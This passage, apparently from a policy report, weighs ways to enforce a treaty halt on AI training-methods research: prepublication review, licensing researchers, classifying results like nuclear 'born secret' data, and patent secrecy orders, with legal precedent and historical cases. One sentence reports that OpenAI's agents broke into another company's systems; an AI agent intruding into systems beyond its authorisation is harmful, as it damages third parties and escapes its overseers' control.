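Prepublication review would reveal little about authors' private lives, because they submit only what they already intend to make public. But it would apply to everyone who publishes on training methods, and they would have to ask permission for as long as the halt lasted.

Prepublication review would slow the spread of ideas but not their use by the people who already have them. A company that never publishes a method would have nothing to submit and could keep using the method in any training run the treaty allows. This is a serious weakness, because companies increasingly keep their algorithmic research to themselves.

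A government could instead copy the intelligence agencies and require review only from people who agree to it, such as inspectors and the staff of the treaty's monitored data centres. After *Snepp* and *Edgar*, American courts might well accept that, at least where the government gives those people confidential information. The number of papers to review would also be manageable. But many of the people covered would work for companies that already vet their papers, so the government would mostly be adding a second review and a legal penalty. People outside the companies' control, such as students, professors and hobbyists like Jordan, would be exempt. Covering them would require the broad scheme, which American courts would probably strike down.

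The power would also be easy to misuse, because a refusal hides the evidence needed to criticise it. If officials block a paper that shows a government system failing, only the author and the officials know what was in it. Some safeguards would add little burden. Congress could treat an agency's silence after 30 days as approval and require a yearly count of refusals with the reason for each. It could also make refusals expire after a year unless a judge renews them, which would force the agency to reconsider methods that someone in another country may already have published.

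## What would it mean to license AI researchers?

Licensing could reach methods that are never published, which prepublication review misses. A licence can cover a person, a project, a facility or a product. A medical licence belongs to a doctor, who keeps it when she changes hospitals. A project licence permits one defined piece of research, so a scientist needs a new one for each project. A facility licence covers a site, such as a nuclear reactor, and a product licence covers a design, such as an aircraft type certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

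*AI Model Registries* (2024) separates licensing, which restricts who may carry out an activity, from mandatory standards, which govern how people carry it out. The paper argues that both work well in mature industries, where people understand how to reduce the risks. AI research is far from mature in this sense.

### Has anyone proposed licensing individuals?

Most AI licensing proposals concern companies, data centres or models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to require a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a compute licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a hundred H100s. Mark and Scher analyse a scheme in which the government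 approves models before release, as it approves aircraft and drugs. An essay on Lawfare points out that a regulator could issue one licence for a model's whole development or separate licences for its stages. None of these schemes would restrict whom a licensed company could hire.

A smaller group of proposals would license people. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) calls it odd that states license professions that serve the public but not the developers whose systems may replace those professionals. It proposes licensing developers of high-risk systems first. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (2020) proposes a regulated profession of "AI architect", whose members would certify products much as chartered civil engineers do. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) takes medicine as its model and proposes national registers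 of developers. Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI* (2021) suggests a treaty under which officials would grant and revoke licences based on an individual's qualifications and actions. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a law-journal article that would require a licence to build commercial AI products and let the profession regulate itself.

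All these proposals aim to prevent bad products, and none would require a licence to look for a cheaper way of training models. The MIRI draft does not require one either, though a state could use licensing to enforce Article VIII.

Software engineers have already had a licence of this kind, and few wanted it. Texas began licensing them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, opposed licensing as premature. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) attributes the licence's failure to broad exemptions, weak enforcement and a lack of interest from other states. A national licensing exam for software engineers attracted 81 candidates in five sittings before its organisers dropped it in 2019.

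### How existing permits work

Since 2003, anyone in the United States who works with select agents has needed approval based on an FBI risk assessment. Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list, including anthrax and Ebola. Applicants send a form and their fingerprints, and FBI staff search criminal, immigration and other records. The law excludes people with serious convictions, users of illegal drugs, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The check usually takes weeks, and approval lasts up to three years. In the scheme's early years, the FBI disqualified fewer than 1% of applicants. Rejected applicants have 180 days to appeal in writing to the department in charge.

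The FBI vets the applicant, while others judge the merits of her experiments. Its checks can also miss a dangerous person. The bureau concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access to anthrax until late 2007, more than four years after the new checks began, and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him.

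Britain licenses research on human embryos project by project. A laboratory applies to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which sends the proposal to outside experts and inspects the premises. The project must serve a purpose listed in the statute, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and must need human embryos to achieve it. No one may keep an embryo in culture beyond 14 days. A licence lasts at most three years, and doing the work without one is a crime. Kathy Niakan, of the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied in September 2015 to edit genes in embryos and got permission in February 2016. The HFEA rarely refuses, and a refused applicant can appeal to a committee and then, on a point of law, to the High Court.

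The closest existing thing to a licence for AI researchers is another British scheme, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Under it, the Foreign Office vets foreign postgraduates and, since 2021, foreign research staff in subjects with possible military uses, including AI and much of engineering and computer science. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. Other applicants must give details of their planned research, career, funding and referees, and should expect to wait at least 30 working days. The Foreign Office rejected 1,104 people in 2022, up from 13 in 2016, according to figures the Guardian published in 2023. Rejected applicants get little explanation. They can ask the same office to review the decision or go to court, but the job offer may well lapse before a court case ends.

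American export rules indirectly restrict who can work on some technologies. The Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A chip company that hires an Iranian engineer may therefore need a licence before she can see its designs. The rules exempt permanent residents and fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 under a parallel set of rules for military technology, after letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone project.

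Australia adopted a similar rule in 2024. Supplying listed defence or dual-use technology to a foreigner within the country is now punishable by up to ten years in prison unless the supplier has a permit or an exemption applies. The exemptions cover Britons, Americans, citizens of other friendly countries, and fundamental research intended for publication.

| Permit | What officials check | Usual time | Refusals | Appeal |
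|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI assessment, select agents | The person's record | Weeks | Under 1% in early years | Department in charge, then court |
| HFEA research licence | Project, premises and responsible scientist | Several months | Rare | Appeals committee, then High Court |
| UK clearance for foreign researchers | Nationality, subject and background | 30 working days or more | 1,104 in 2022 | Same department, then court |
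| US export licence for sharing technology | The technology and the recipient's nationality | Up to 90 days, longer if agencies disagree | A minority | Senior Commerce official, with little court review |
| Australian defence-trade permit | The technology, the recipient and the use | About 15 to 35 working days | Few | Minister, then a tribunal |

Export law is a poor template for a halt because its research exemption leaves open publication unrestricted. The law controls what companies keep secret, since a government that fears foreign rivals worries most about its own side's secrets. A halt would also have to cover open publication, because anyone can use a published training method. Scher and colleagues would need to drop the exemption, and the universities that rely on it would then oppose the change.

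### Chinese travel controls

China controls some of its leading AI researchers without licensing them. In May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, Chinese agencies began requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Some previously only had to report their trips. Nuclear scientists and executives at state firms have faced such limits for years. Officials now also select individuals at private AI firms, based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer.

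In late September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval to travel, even for short trips, and that officials plan to add more people. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the ministry responsible did not respond to requests for comment.

Published rules go further for some people. Since 15 September, Chinese authorities have been able to impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to industrial or technological security, as AFP reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), citing the state-run China Daily, reports that the bans apply to people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten that security. In October the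 commerce ministry proposed adding 40 items to the list of controlled technologies, most of them aimed at AI, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A longer list would give officials more grounds to suspect AI researchers.

These measures keep knowledge inside China but do not stop the research. They matter for a treaty because a government that has already identified its most important AI researchers could later tell them to stop work. They also give researchers fewer protections than a licence would. A licensing office has to publish criteria and answer applications, but a Chinese engineer may learn that she is on the list only when an official tells her. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may now leave China earlier in their careers. A research licence in any one country would give students who expected to need one the same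 incentive to leave early.

### Where could the line go?

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence, and for AI it could do so by employer, by computation, by subject or by access to secrets.

Researchers at the largest companies would be the easiest to license. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 of them, and their employers could check a register before hiring. But a law covering only these employees would miss independent researchers like Keller Jordan, whose Muon optimiser came out of a competition in which contestants need eight rented H100 GPUs for only minutes.

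A licensing threshold based on computation would cover independent researchers if it were low enough. A student could rent eight H100s for a day for $576, at $3 per chip per hour. At full speed they would perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifteenth of the MIRI draft's lower threshold. Much useful work needs far less computation. The largest experiments in Gundlach's comparison of old and new designs took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 17 minutes and a typical home computer in one to three hours. A threshold low enough to cover those experiments would require licences for people with gaming PCs.

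Licensing by subject would cover everyone who works on training methods, whatever their equipment. That might mean most of the 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences, plus students and hobbyists. Suppose 70,000 people apply, 20 of them intend to break the ban, and vetting spots half of those while wrongly refusing 1% of everyone else. Vetting would then stop ten of the 20, give licences to the other ten, and turn away about 700 honest researchers.

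The larger problem is that most of the people who would undermine the thresholds have no bad intentions. The FBI's checks are meant to identify applicants who might misuse a pathogen. A cheaper training method weakens a treaty whatever its inventor's intentions, so a researcher's record doesn't help predict the danger. A medical exam protects patients by keeping out bad doctors, but an AI exam would be counterproductive, because the researchers who scored best would be the most likely to find what the treaty forbids.

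Officials would therefore have to judge projects, as the HFEA does. The HFEA oversees a few dozen embryo projects at a time, while a single AI conference received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. Embryologists also know what they will do for the next three years, whereas AI researchers can abandon an idea within hours and try another, and they learn how much computation a method saves only by running it. If each change needed new permission, a five-month wait like Niakan's would end most of this work. A general licence for "optimisation research" would permit the discoveries that the treaty is meant to prevent.

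A licensing rule that used degrees as a shortcut for judging competence would disadvantage self-taught researchers. Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's early GPT papers, had no doctorate. A rule based on nationality would disadvantage foreigners. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Licensing delays would be a problem for academics, since a doctoral student may have funding for only four or five years. Postgraduate courses would also need some arrangement for students who can't qualify for a licence without first doing research.

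A government could license more narrowly by requiring personal approval only for people who enter monitored data centres or handle confidential training methods, much as it does for work with anthrax. This would cover a few thousand people who already accept security rules at work. It would reduce leaks but would not cover a student using rented chips. Enforcing a personal licence that did would require officials to monitor cloud providers and home computers as well.

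### Licences and professional speech

American states license many occupations that consist largely of talking, including law, psychotherapy and dietetics. For years, many lower courts treated what these professionals said to clients as "professional speech", which a state could regulate more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that discouraged abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap abortions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. It recognised that states have more leeway in two situations: when they require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services, and when they regulate conduct in a way that affects speech only incidentally.

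On 31 March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court applied this to a licence holder. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in Colorado, only talks with her clients. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, with penalties of a fine, probation or loss of licence. The lower courts had upheld the law as regulation of professional conduct. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one, holding that a state cannot turn her speech into conduct by calling it treatment. The justices sent the case back to be judged under strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*).

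Colorado had argued that its law belonged to a long tradition of licensing. Justice Gorsuch replied that states began licensing counsellors only in 1976, and that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for a profession without dictating its members' views. A government defending a research licence would have even less history to cite, because no American state has required scientists in general to hold a licence to do research. Colorado also conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice that Chiles could not. A research licence would allow no such exception, since its purpose would be to stop unlicensed people from doing the research.

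The government's best reply is in Justice Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sotomayor joined. Kagan agreed that Colorado had taken sides in a debate, but thought a law that was based on subject and neutral between viewpoints would be a harder case. She noted that courts sometimes relax their scrutiny when there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas they dislike. A licence for research on efficient training might fit that description, because it would apply to researchers regardless of their views on AI. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states even more room to regulate. Three justices might therefore be open to the argument, two short of a majority.

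Lawyers disagree about how much licensing law will survive *Chiles*. *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026), an opinion piece by Brett Ewer, argues that laws against giving paid advice without a licence are now in danger, especially in young professions such as dietetics. Ewer has a stake in the question, having lobbied on such laws for CrossFit, a fitness company. From the other side, a SCOTUSblog column raises the question of whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise suicide. Both readings stretch a decision that the Court called narrow, but neither offers much support for licensing theorists.

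Two older cases make that harder still. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) the Court threw out the punishment of a union leader who had not obtained an organiser's card before urging workers at a Texas rally to join a union. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) a man whose registration as an investment adviser had been revoked won the right to go on publishing a financial newsletter. The Court decided *Lowe* by interpreting the statute, but three justices would have ruled for him on constitutional grounds. They distinguished advising a particular client from publishing for the general public, and a research paper falls in the second category.

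American law would therefore probably allow the government to require a licence for large training experiments, since nobody has a recognised right to experiment. It probably would not allow a licence requirement for working out a new optimiser on paper and discussing it with colleagues, even if the procedure met the *Freedman* conditions. Licensing only the experiments would still be of some use to a government, because most ideas about training fail and researchers need experiments to find out which ones work.

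### What a revocable career would cost

A licence can stop work before a result exists, which review and classification cannot do. It is also easy to enforce against anyone with an employer, because a company or university need only check a register. A researcher who loses her licence must stop that day. The people who first proposed licensing developers saw another advantage. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* argues that an engineer whose signature a product requires is in a stronger position to object if her company acts unethically. That works if she answers to a professional body. If she answers to a government enforcing a treaty, the licence makes her less dependent on her employer but more dependent on the state.

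How much a researcher loses under licensing depends on the procedure. The due process clause of the US Constitution requires the government to treat people fairly before taking away their property or liberty. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before suspending a driver's licence. They add that when the public is in immediate danger, courts let officials act first and hold the hearing later. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' licences on the basis of classified evidence that the pilots could not see. A researcher accused of planning a secret project might also face a hearing based on evidence she could not see.

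Mark and Scher also suggest that licences should lapse unless the holder renews them. A licence with no end date would give the holder a lasting legal interest, whereas the government could let a short one expire without proving misconduct. They had companies and models in mind, and a company can spread the risk of losing a licence across many products. For an individual researcher, an official would decide every two or three years whether she could keep working in her field. The officials who revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 held a hearing first, but an official who let a licence lapse might not have to.

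British embryologists get written reasons for licensing decisions and can appeal to a committee. The same protections, and a licence term longer than the embryologists' three years, would make an AI researcher's position more secure. She would still depend on the licensing body's judgment, because nobody can prove in advance that a research project will find nothing dangerous. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were asking the government to help slow AI down, even though its president opposes putting brakes on it. Fewer might have signed if that government had been about to renew their licences.

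## Can AI results be classified like nuclear secrets?

Classification controls information, whoever holds it, whereas a licence controls a person. Most American secrets fall under an executive order that covers only the government's own information. A separate statute for nuclear weapons also covers private people's ideas. A ban on AI research would need something closer to that statute.

### Ordinary classification and Directive 189

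The ordinary rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- the official has the authority to classify;
- the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls the information;
- the subject is on a list that includes weapons, intelligence, and scientific matters relating to national security;
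- disclosure could be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe.

The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

The ownership condition prevents the government from classifying most AI research. The government could classify a training method that a defence contractor developed for it, but not the optimiser that Keller Jordan described in a blog post. Mark and Scher agree that no agency has standing authority to classify private AI research and that Congress would have to create that authority.

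Federally funded university research has a further protection under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of such work, the government is supposed to classify it rather than impose a lesser restriction. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, as did the Defense Department in 2010. No president appears to have revoked it since.

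The directive is weaker than universities sometimes imply. A president can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, so a law classifying AI methods would override it. Even with the directive in place, agencies have kept writing restrictive clauses into grants and contracts, as the universities' 2008 survey found.

### Information born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data (unrelated to the MIRI draft's Restricted Research). It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data, so even an idea that a private person has at home is restricted from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information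 "born secret." It stays restricted until officials decide that publishing it involves no undue risk.

The Act has two main offences. Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country can bring life imprisonment. Disclosing it with "reason to believe" that it will be used that way can bring ten years. Mark and Scher mention only the first offence, but the government has relied on the second against a publisher.

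Officials have used the law against private work. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine burned 3,000 printed copies. Around 1970 the commission told KMS Industries, a Michigan company, that its privately developed ideas for driving fusion with lasers were Restricted Data. The commission stopped the work for a time, then let the company continue under a secrecy agreement.

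The doctrine may already cover some AI-generated text. If a chatbot produced an accurate account of a secret warhead design, the text would fit the definition.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland had no access to classified documents. He used public sources to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works and called his article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

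On 27 February 1979 *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

The case then proceeded partly in secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, because accepting them would have meant signing agreements that limited what they could say. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed hearing, but could not tell their clients what they had heard.

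On 26 March Warren offered both sides a last chance to settle through a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested the idea, and had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could someday raise the same conflict. The magazine declined, so Warren issued an injunction.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would also need a large industry and gifted scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But Bethe, now a witness for the government, swore that the article described design concepts missing from the public literature. Warren concluded that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive research and get the bomb sooner.

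In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had shown little harm from their publication beyond embarrassment, and no statute had specifically forbidden it. He also relied on the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a mistaken ruling for it could contribute to thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo.

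The appeal moved slowly. A Supreme Court order reproduced by Leagle (1979) records that in June an appeals judge partly refused to speed it up and that the hearing was set for 10 September. The Supreme Court declined to intervene.

Meanwhile, other people kept finding the secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory listed published sources in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Parker, 2009).

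Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, explained the design in a letter to another senator. The government sued the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, over the letter. On 16 September the *Press Connection* of Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in full, according to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*.

The government gave up the next day. A news report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, describes energy officials as more interested in finding whoever had leaked information than in prosecuting the Madison paper. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

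No appeals court ruled on whether the government may forbid a private citizen to publish what he worked out from public sources. Parker writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but that precedent is weak because a single trial judge wrote the opinion at a preliminary stage and the appeals court vacated the injunction.

### Would a court accept the same for AI?

Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would lead to classic prior restraints. They point out that classification does not by itself prevent publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask the courts to block publication. Judges would require hard evidence to block an AI paper, as they would for any prior restraint. Judge Warren had such evidence in the hydrogen bomb case, because the bomb's power was beyond dispute. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for blocking speech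 because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

The best reply comes from Warren's own findings, which treated the head start that publication would give as immediate damage, even though any country using the article would have needed years to build a bomb. Defenders of a research ban could make the same argument about a paper that cuts training computation to a third, which gives its readers about a year of ordinary progress. They could add that a wrongly blocked paper can still be published later, but publication can't be undone. If Congress had passed a statute, they would also have what Warren called the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers.

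The reply is good on immediacy but weaker on the danger itself. In 1979 both sides agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas people now disagree about whether a more capable AI model would be catastrophic at all. The evidence of harmful AI behaviour has grown since Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. But that evidence concerns particular models, and a judge would want to know what one paper adds to the danger.

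"Disparity of risk" also has no obvious limit. A government would have its strongest case if it restricted a narrow category of results and demonstrated the danger, for instance by showing that a named method lets a small, unregistered cluster produce a model with a dangerous ability that testers have measured. It could not make that case for efficiency research in general.

### Secrecy orders on patents

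The United States also uses the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to silence private inventors every year. Patent officials screen new applications for sensitive subjects and send the ones they flag to a defence agency. If the agency's head thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The patent office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent, and the inventor may not discuss the invention without permission.

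Violating a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both (Sierra IP Law, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*). The violator can also lose the invention and any claim to compensation. A peacetime order lasts a year, but the patent commissioner must renew it every year that the agency asks. An order issued during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

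The latest official table, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, runs to fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Private share of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
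| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |

Over the five years, 76 of 674 new orders (11%) went to private inventors, meaning people who invented without government money or involvement. The share varies too much from year to year to show a trend, and in fiscal 2018 it was about half (43 of 85). The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, which sponsored 281 of the new orders. For fiscal 2025, the video talk *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors. These figures still need an official source.

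Secrecy orders on patent applications are rare. About 50 of 600,000 applications a year receive one, or one in 12,000, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That rate fits 2020, but in 2024 it was about one in 1,700. The orders vary in severity. Of the 2024 orders, 145 were of the mildest military type, which applies export controls and still allows some disclosure. Another 102 were of the general type, which forbids disclosure without express consent.

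An inventor can ask the agency for compensation. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Losses are hard to prove, because an inventor who may not show the device to anyone has no customers, licensees or investors to cite. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and cancelled demonstrations could support a claim, but after a trial the inventor got nothing because his evidence was speculative.

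Secrecy orders on private inventors look like prior restraints. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought them particularly open to a First Amendment challenge but knew of no such challenge. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) later asked whether any invention released from secrecy that year had since received a patent, and the patent office had no record of one.

For AI, the main limit of the Act is that it applies only to people who seek patents, so it would not cover a student who posts an optimiser online without filing for one. Google did apply for a patent on the transformer, in late May 2017, and posted the paper about three weeks later. An agency that wanted to suppress the design would have had to recognise its importance within those three weeks, from small experiments on machine translation.

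### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

The best evidence on how such orders affect research comes from the Second World War. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the patent office issued between 1940 and 1945, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them soon after the war ended, so Gross could follow the inventions once they became public. He compared how often later patents cited these inventions and others from the same period and fields, and tracked what the affected firms went on to patent.

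He found that the policy succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. It also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made them harder to commercialise. Firms that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the orders ended.

Officials chose which inventions to keep secret, and this could bias the comparison either way. They presumably picked important ones, which others would normally have cited more often, so the true damage could be larger than the estimate. But some may have had only military uses and would have led to little civilian work anyway. The wartime orders were also short, while a halt to AI might keep methods secret for decades.

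Slowing later invention is the purpose of a halt, so a supporter could welcome Gross's results, though the lost work included civilian products that nobody wanted to stop. If firms avoid a field for fifteen years after a few years of secrecy, a government also could not easily restart AI research when the halt ended.

### How much of what is secret needs to be?

Insiders regularly say that the government classifies too much. In 2004 Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. The same year Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classified information did not need to be. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen a trace of a threat to national security from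 the papers' publication.

These are estimates by people with access, and nobody outside the government can check them. They are still plausible, because officials who classify documents have the same lopsided incentives as manuscript reviewers. Government agencies also reported about 49 million decisions in 2017 that applied existing classifications to new documents, a volume that makes careful judgment unlikely.

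Overclassification would be harder to detect with AI methods than with diplomatic cables. Anyone who reads an old cable can see whether it was harmless, but testing a secret training method may require a training run that the treaty forbids.

Secrecy would also hide the evidence needed to run the halt. Published estimates of algorithmic progress come largely from open papers and models. If new methods were secret, neither legislators nor independent researchers could tell whether a compute threshold was too high or whether the restrictions had lasted too long.

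### A training method under a born-secret rule

Suppose Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that Restricted Data included "all data" on methods that halve the computation needed to train a general-purpose model. An Indian doctoral student in Pittsburgh tries a new optimiser on a rented chip, and it trains a small model in half the usual time. If the saving also holds for large models, which she has no way of knowing, her notes are secret as soon as she writes them.

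#### Who decides

An agency would have to write a guide that turned the statute into lists of techniques. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can spend 90 days on the draft of an ordinary rule and another 90 on the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. If the computation needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it would halve during eight months of procedure. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process, which would be faster, but no outsider would comment on what researchers may not say.

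Researchers might not be able to read the full list either. It would name the methods most useful for building powerful AI, so it would be worth stealing, and the agency would probably classify parts of it. The student could ask whether her optimiser is on the list, but when *The Progressive*'s editors asked the Department of Energy a similar question, the government sued to stop them from publishing.

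#### Who needs clearance

Under a born-secret rule, the student may not describe her result to her supervisor until both have clearance. A Top Secret clearance often takes more than half a year, and normally only American citizens qualify, though foreigners can get limited access to some lower-level secrets. The number of people would be manageable, since about four million already hold American clearances and the 70,000 who attend the leading AI conferences would add less than 2%.

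That would exclude much of the field. According to MacroPolo, more than 60% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees abroad. Some have since become citizens, but nobody knows how many would pass a security check, or how many would leave rather than undergo one. The student from India could not get full clearance, so the government would have to make an exception for her or forbid her to continue her own work.

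The atomic bomb project made such exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, before he became an American citizen in 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A government worried about spies like Fuchs might exclude scientists like Fermi, but a citizenship rule would not have excluded Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and also passed secrets from Los Alamos.

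#### Rediscovery

If a second student, in Lausanne, found the same optimiser a month later and posted it, American law would not normally reach her. In the *Progressive* case the government argued that information can remain restricted after it has appeared in public. On that view, an American professor could break the law by teaching a method that her students can read on a Swiss website. In 2010, after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables, the White House told federal employees that the cables were still classified and that they should not read them without authorisation. Civil servants found that rule awkward for a few months, and a similar rule would be hard to impose on a whole scientific field.

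If two Americans make the discovery separately, officials have to tell both to stop. The order confirms to each that the method works, which small experiments alone could not have shown. Classifying the Argonne physicists' letter had the same effect.

#### Open-source code

Many researchers develop methods in public repositories, where each copy of a project carries its full history. By the time an agency notices an important change, thousands of people may have downloaded it. The agency could order American hosting companies to delete the code, but it could not recall the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy could tell from the deletion which change mattered.

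The offence of disclosing data with "reason to believe" that it will help a foreign country would also need rewriting. Almost any good paper on training helps foreigners who read it, so the offence would cover nearly every author. The separate offence that requires intent would cover almost none of them.

#### Enforcement

Mark and Scher explain that prosecutions for leaks are rare because evidence at a public trial may reveal more secrets, so officials prefer internal penalties such as dismissal. These penalties work on people with government jobs or clearances, but not on a hobbyist. In 1979 the industrial work of enriching uranium was a second barrier, since a magazine's readers could not do it. With AI, chips would have to be the second barrier, and that barrier weakens as algorithms improve.

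Classification would work best inside the large companies, which already guard their methods. It could slow leaks to rivals, but it would not by itself end the research. The Atomic Energy Act aimed to keep weapons knowledge for the American government, which went on using that knowledge, whereas a halt to AI research requires that nobody use a forbidden method.

The treaty's Research Controls division would need to see restricted methods from every member state, but the Act forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries, apart from authorised exceptions, until enforceable international safeguards exist. Congress would have to allow American officials to show the most sensitive results to an office that includes Chinese officials.

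### Has anyone tried?

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss about a meeting he had with Biden administration officials earlier that year. He said they told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. Former officials dispute his account of the administration's plans, and no record of the meeting has become public. Andreessen invests in AI companies and was supporting Trump by then, so he had reasons to make the administration sound alarming, though that doesn't show that he invented the remark. If an official did say this, the administration would have needed a new law to do it.

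No bill, order or agency rule made public by early October 2026 appears to classify privately produced AI research. The closest measure was the June export-control order on two Anthropic models, which did not restrict published papers.

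## What would monitoring researchers' communications involve?

A ban on a training method restrains only the people whom officials can catch using it. Officials can fairly easily watch a company with a thousand employees, but three friends working on a method at home are much harder to find. To find them, officials would have to learn whom researchers work for, whom they contact or what they tell each other.

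### From declarations to devices

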